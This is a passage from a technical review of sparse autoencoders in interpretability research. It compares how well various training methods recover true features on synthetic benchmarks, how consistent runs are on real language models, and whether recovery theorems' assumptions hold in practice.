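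The second change helps with rare features. If a feature appears in a fraction ρ of the data points, its average gradient is proportional to ρ, so ordinary gradient descent learns the benchmark's rarest feature at least 800 times more slowly than its most common one. Adam, the usual optimiser, reduces this disparity, but under the bound that Vafaii and colleagues derive for it, the disparity is still a factor of at least 28. BeFOND divides out the frequency, so it learns all features at the same rate under idealised conditions, with the inferred activations held fixed.

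The table shows the average cosine similarity between neurons and features paired one to one, and F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. "Modified" methods have retuned sparsity and extra steps to prevent dead neurons.

| Method | Average cosine | F1, rarest features | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
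| ReLU with L1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 |

(The modified methods have one run each, and the others are averages over three.)

Dead neurons account for much of the failure of the standard methods. In JumpReLU, a ReLU with a learned threshold for each neuron, about half of the neurons die. If the dead neurons match features only as well as random directions do, about 0.14, the live ones average about 0.82. The same calculation gives only 0.58 for BatchTopK, so its live neurons are poorly aligned too.

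BeFOND still has the best scores. It leads the best modified method by only 0.04 in average cosine, but its advantage is larger on rare features. Its F1 over all 16,384 features is 0.97, close to that of the classifiers trained with labels, although Vafaii and colleagues turned off a benchmark setting that links the strength of specific features to that of general ones. On language-model data, their implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

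These data violate the co-occurrence condition of the 2025 theorem. The condition limits ρ₂ to 1/√n, which is 0.0078 here, but ρ₂ is 1 because every specific feature always appears with a more general one. Exceeding 1/√n therefore does not always prevent recovery, although Chen and colleagues observed a drop near that value.

### Narrow networks can score higher

Increasing the width from 4,096 to 16,384 neurons lowered BatchTopK's average cosine from 0.73 to 0.54. The wider network did not necessarily find fewer features, because the average covers only one pair per neuron. The narrower network can therefore miss three quarters of the features without lowering its average.

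*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an ideal control whose decoder consists of the 4,096 most common true features. This control gets an average cosine of 1, but its recovery rate over the whole dictionary would be 25%.

The ranking of methods also depends on width. Matching Pursuit did poorly in the standard benchmark but beat all the other unmodified baselines in the table. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that more expressive ways of choosing active neurons can overfit the overlap between features. But expressiveness alone can't be the problem, because BeFOND's inference is also more expressive and it recovers the features well.

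Overlap matters when it is severe. Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of dimensions while keeping 4,096 neurons and 16,384 features. In 256 dimensions, BatchTopK scored 0.49 and BeFOND without interaction between features scored 0.28. Allowing active features to suppress overlapping ones raised BeFOND's score to 0.69. More dimensions didn't always help BatchTopK, which scored 0.73 in 768 dimensions but 0.64 in 1,536.

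### Why some tests succeed and others fail

The smaller tests use similar data but get opposite results. The table includes the earlier experiment by Korznikov and colleagues and gives Plascencia's best cell for each width.

| Study and method | Features | Dimensions | Active per point | Neurons | Recovery rate (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, TopK | 128 | 42 | 3 or 20 | 8,192 | 98.4% (0.9) |
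| Korznikov and colleagues, TopK | 3,200 | 100 | about 20 | 3,200 | 99.9% (0.8) |
| Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK | 3,200 | 100 | about 20 | 3,200 | 0.1% (0.8) |
| Plascencia, L1 | 256 | 64 | about 6 | 256 | 9% (0.9) |
| Plascencia, L1 | 256 | 64 | about 6 | 512 | 13% (0.9) |

Plascencia's strict threshold of 0.95 makes the failure look more complete, but recovery is also poor at lower thresholds. At 0.9, the best cell recovers only 13% of the features. Since the median best cosine is below 0.8 in every cell, a threshold of 0.8 would still leave more than half of the features unrecovered in a typical run.

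The data don't explain it either. Korznikov and colleagues' data have eight times as many features per dimension as Plascencia's, with more of them active at once, and TopK still recovers nearly all of them. Plascencia's data also contain about 8,000 examples of each feature that doesn't depend on another.

Extra neurons help somewhat. With the same penalty and nesting, going from 256 to 512 neurons raised the number of features above 0.9 from 15 to 34. Chen and colleagues use at least four neurons per feature, which would be 1,024 here. But Korznikov and colleagues succeed with one neuron per feature, so extra width isn't always necessary.

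The most likely remaining cause is the training method, particularly how it enforces sparsity. TopK constrains sparsity at each data point and bias adaptation constrains it for each neuron, while BatchTopK constrains it only across the whole batch. One of the modifications that raised BatchTopK's benchmark score from 0.53 to 0.81 reserves room for each neuron's strongest activation, which adds some control over individual neurons.

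Plascencia's L1 penalty imposes no such limit, and it is weak. Even at its strongest setting, the penalty on the true code would be only about 1% of the loss of a network that outputs zero. A single-pass encoder can't produce that code exactly, because a neuron aligned with an absent feature still receives interference with a typical size of about 0.5. Using many neurons to cancel the errors may therefore lower the loss more than a sparse code would. In the benchmark, where the training procedure adjusts the L1 penalty until about 35 neurons are active, the same type of network reaches an average cosine of 0.65.

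But a stronger penalty may not be enough. In Plascencia's tests, raising the penalty from 0.003 to 0.01 made the codes slightly denser and lowered the median cosine from 0.73 to 0.58. Running TopK or the grouped method on the same data would test this explanation directly, and could be done quickly, since training 20 networks on small batches took less than ten minutes.

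## What the guarantees say about features in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they can't measure a recovery rate. Instead, they mainly measure agreement between training runs that start from different random weights. They also use benchmark scores and comparisons with networks that keep some of their weights random.

### What agreement can show

If two runs both recover a feature closely, their neurons for it must also be close to each other. When each neuron has a cosine of 0.975 with the feature, an angle of about 13 degrees, the two neurons are at most about 26 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.9. Independent errors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a cosine of 0.95 with the feature in each run is usually enough to reach 0.9.

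Agreement between runs doesn't show that they have learned the true features. A sparsity penalty can favour a merged code for "dog" and "border collie", in which one decoder vector lies halfway between the two features. Two runs that both learn this code agree perfectly. Further runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they all share the data and the loss that cause it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. They measure it by pairing the neurons of two runs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine over the pairs. They describe this score as a practical lower bound on the score that a run would get against the true features, but the merged code is a counterexample because its agreement is 1 and its average cosine with the true features is only 0.85.

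Agreement between runs can also understate recovery. When Song and colleagues trained networks with 160 neurons on data with 80 features, the average cosine with the true features was 0.95, but agreement was only 0.77. When there are more neurons than features, several neurons can match the same feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different sets.

The score also needs a baseline. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK scored 0.97 against the true features and a standard ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63. Sixteen random directions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU autoencoder did little better than chance.

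### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 neurons on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired the neurons across the two runs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a neuron as shared if both pairings matched it to the same neuron with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their neurons. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 neurons, 30% were shared.

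With nine runs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of neurons appeared in only one. Runs could differ harmlessly if the model has more features than the autoencoder has neurons and each run learns a different selection, but random selection would leave far fewer neurons unique to one run. If each run learned a random 42% of a common pool, two runs would share 42% of their features, but the chance that the other eight runs all missed a given feature would be 0.58⁸, or 1.3%. Many neurons are therefore much harder to reproduce than others, either because training rarely finds their features or because they don't correspond to features at all.

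Some of the unmatched neurons are still easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. On average, though, neurons that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

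*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds that the stable neurons carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Their individual directions change from run to run, but together they lie in subspaces that do recur. For example, two runs might find the same plane but learn axes within it that are 45 degrees apart. Finding the same plane would be useful to someone who needs only the plane, but a recovery theorem guarantees particular directions.

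Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They reached an average agreement of 0.80 with TopK on Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.14 for random directions. However, they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, and they used half as many neurons as Paulo and Belrose, who had found that narrower networks agree more.

Common features are more reproducible than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Neurons | Average cosine between runs |
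|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The studies disagree about which method is most consistent. TopK is more consistent than an L1 penalty in Song and colleagues' tests, but Paulo and Belrose find the opposite. One possible reason is that the L1 network in Song's tests had many rarely active neurons, which lowered its average.

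### The grouped method on real models

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 neurons on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared six runs. With their grouped method, 0.37% of neurons (about 240) had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron in another run, compared with 0.32% (about 210) for TopK. The variation between pairs of runs was about 0.01 percentage points, so the difference between the methods is real, but small.

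Nearly all of these matches are among the neurons with the strongest peak activations. In the top tenth, 3.66% of the grouped method's neurons had a match, and these make up about 99% of all its matches. An L1 penalty gave more consistent neurons than either method by most criteria, but the grouped method did better among the 30 or so strongest.

These numbers limit how much the method can have recovered. If both runs had a neuron with a cosine of at least 0.975 to the same feature, those two neurons would count as a match. A typical pair of runs has only about 240 matches, so both runs can have recovered at most about 240 of the same features that closely. The theorem guarantees that every feature gets a neuron whose alignment with it approaches 1. So either this layer has only a few hundred features, which is hard to believe for a language model, or the method failed to recover most of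 them that closely. The runs could still have recovered more features less precisely, since two neurons with independent errors and a cosine of 0.8 to the same feature would have a cosine of only about 0.64 to each other, too low to count as a match.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. It came first on four of nine measures in a comparison with six other methods. For example, it explained 90% of the variance and kept 97% of its neurons alive. It had the lowest score for classifying concepts from a few neurons, but all seven methods scored between 0.956 and 0.959. Chen and colleagues present these results as further support for their claim that the method reliably recovers features. But none of the nine measures compares a neuron with a true feature, and networks on synthetic data have explained most of the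 variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

### More data and wider networks

Low agreement could simply mean that training was too short. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. But by Paulo and Belrose's test, only 2.2% of a BatchTopK autoencoder's neurons on Gemma 2 2B matched the full run. The share rose to 16.9% with 25 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

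More data therefore seems to help, but the runs with less data may have differed because they made fewer updates. Ghosh and colleagues say that each run used every selected activation once, in batches of 2,048, which implies about 2,400 updates for the smallest run and 244,000 for the full one. However, they also say that the number of steps was the same across runs.

The runs also appear to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the neuron has the same index in both networks, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently. One of those pairs has a cosine below 0.2. A shared start could inflate agreement, so these percentages may overstate what independent runs would share. The same concern applies to Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind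 initialised every network in it with the same seed.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on part of the data eventually learn the same features as a run on all of it. The proof assumes that the best network is unique up to reordering and that training reaches it, but both assumptions are in doubt.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to derive the uniqueness instead. They assume X = HV with sparse, nonnegative coefficients and prove that a sufficiently good autoencoder with m neurons recovers feature i if

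p_i ≥ C (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + …),

where the features are in order of frequency, p_i is the frequency of feature i, and C is a constant. In words, a feature must be common compared with everything the network has no room for. The theorem covers networks whose error is within a fixed factor of the best possible, and it doesn't show that gradient descent finds one.

The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If p_i is proportional to 1/i² and C is 1, it covers only the 64 most common features in a network with 4,096 neurons. The theory also predicts that larger networks keep the features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in networks with 4,096 neurons had a match above 0.7 in every larger network, up to 131,072 neurons. Networks trained on different data shared between 26%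 and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores sparsity, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.

This is better evidence than agreement between two identical training runs, because a mistake that depends on the network's size or the choice of texts should disappear when those change. A mistake that comes from how concepts co-occur in all text could remain. The results cover only embedding models, so they may not apply to the intermediate layers of a language model.

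When features are nested, Peng and colleagues guarantee only that neurons are active at the right times. If "border collie" never appears without "dog", then for any λ ≥ 0,

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ = (h₁ + λh₂)v₁ + h₂(v₂ − λv₁).

The right-hand side uses "dog" and "border collie" neurons on the same data points as the left. But with λ = 1 and perpendicular features, the second direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with v₂, so a neuron with that direction would detect border collies perfectly and still fail a recovery test.

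### Random baselines

A measure used as a substitute for recovery is useful only if networks that can't have recovered the features score badly on it. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from random weights, but froze the decoder vectors, froze the encoder vectors, or kept each decoder vector's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

The restricted decoder did almost as well as full training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It sometimes scored higher at editing facts in the model's output, such as changing the country a city belongs to without affecting the city's language.

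This restriction still lets the decoder learn a good deal about the features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. Turning the vector by the permitted 37 degrees can raise the cosine to about 0.6, or to nearly 0.7 for whichever of the 73,728 neurons starts closest to the feature. But if the starting directions are uniformly random, the decoder can't reach the 0.8 that recovery tests usually require. The encoder is free to learn, and the interpretability score depends only on when neurons are active.

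Fully freezing the weights lowered most scores, and explained variance fell to about 60%. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of neurons had an interpretability score above 0.7. Accuracy at classifying texts by a single neuron fell less, from 70% for the fully trained network to 65% for the frozen encoder. Since guessing gives 50%, random encoder vectors achieved three quarters of the trained network's improvement over guessing. With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

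Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that this is a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They also cite a 2025 paper by Heap and co-authors whose title states its main claim, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the input. A neuron that responds to a particular word can therefore be easy to interpret even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

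### The theorem's conditions on real activations

Chen and colleagues' theorem places conditions on V and H, which are unknown, so nobody can check those conditions directly. The indirect evidence is worse for some conditions than for others.

**Linear features.** The theorem requires X = HV to hold exactly. On Gemma, the grouped method leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained, which could be noise, rare features or a failure of the linear model. Paulo and Belrose cite evidence for features that aren't single directions and suggest that different runs may approximate them differently. For example, if a model placed the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, the directions for neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and two perpendicular axes and their negatives would be enough to reconstruct all seven.

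**Bounded sparsity.** The grouped method's network on Gemma has 309 active neurons on average. The number of active features may be much lower, because a network can use far more active neurons than there are features, as Plascencia's did. But even with 20 active features of equal weight, the theorem would require about 10⁵⁵ neurons for n = 65,536. It also requires the squared coefficients to be far above log log n / log n, which is 0.22 here, and each of the 20 squared coefficients would be only 0.05.

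**Incoherence.** The cosines between decoder vectors are easy to measure but may differ from those between the true features. In the merged code for dogs, the two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71 although the features are perpendicular. The theorem also assumes that V is random and Gaussian, but related concepts in a language model may well have related directions.

**Equal frequency.** No feature can be rarer than the most common one by more than a power of log n. In Song and colleagues' table, neurons' activation frequencies differ by a factor of almost six million. No finite data set can violate a condition that allows any fixed power, but with n = 16,384, covering this range takes about the seventh power of log n. The features' frequencies may differ from the neurons', but word frequencies in text are also very unequal.

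When Korznikov and colleagues spread the feature frequencies in their synthetic data between 0.0003% and 6%, TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43%, and it missed mostly rare features.

The **low co-occurrence** condition is where the theorem conflicts most clearly with real data. For n = 10,000, co-occurrence must be far below 1%, but a feature nested in a broader one co-occurs with it 100% of the time, so one strictly nested pair is enough to break the condition. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs, including "jazz" and "John Coltrane", from the activations of a single autoencoder with 131,072 neurons.

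### Methods that work outside their theorems

The theory's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and there is good evidence for this. Song and colleagues explain TopK's consistency with a uniqueness theorem that, for 16 features with three active at a time, requires 3 × 560², or 940,800, points. Their network scored 0.97 against the true features with only 50,000. Vafaii and colleagues also succeeded on synthetic data full of nested concepts.

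Chen and colleagues defend their assumption of Gaussian features by pointing out that their synthetic tests use features drawn uniformly from a sphere and still show the predicted pattern. But a Gaussian vector rescaled to length one is uniformly distributed on the sphere, so the tests change only the lengths of the features, which hardly vary in high dimensions anyway. The tests leave open whether the method tolerates features with related directions.

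Their other argument is that the method works well on real language models, whose features aren't Gaussian, in that it gives good reconstruction, competitive benchmark scores and slightly more agreement than TopK. The synthetic examples are more convincing because they measure recovery itself under conditions the theorems exclude. A similar test for language models would need synthetic data with the same combination of nested concepts, very unequal frequencies and related directions. Its usefulness would still depend on how well those data imitate real activations.
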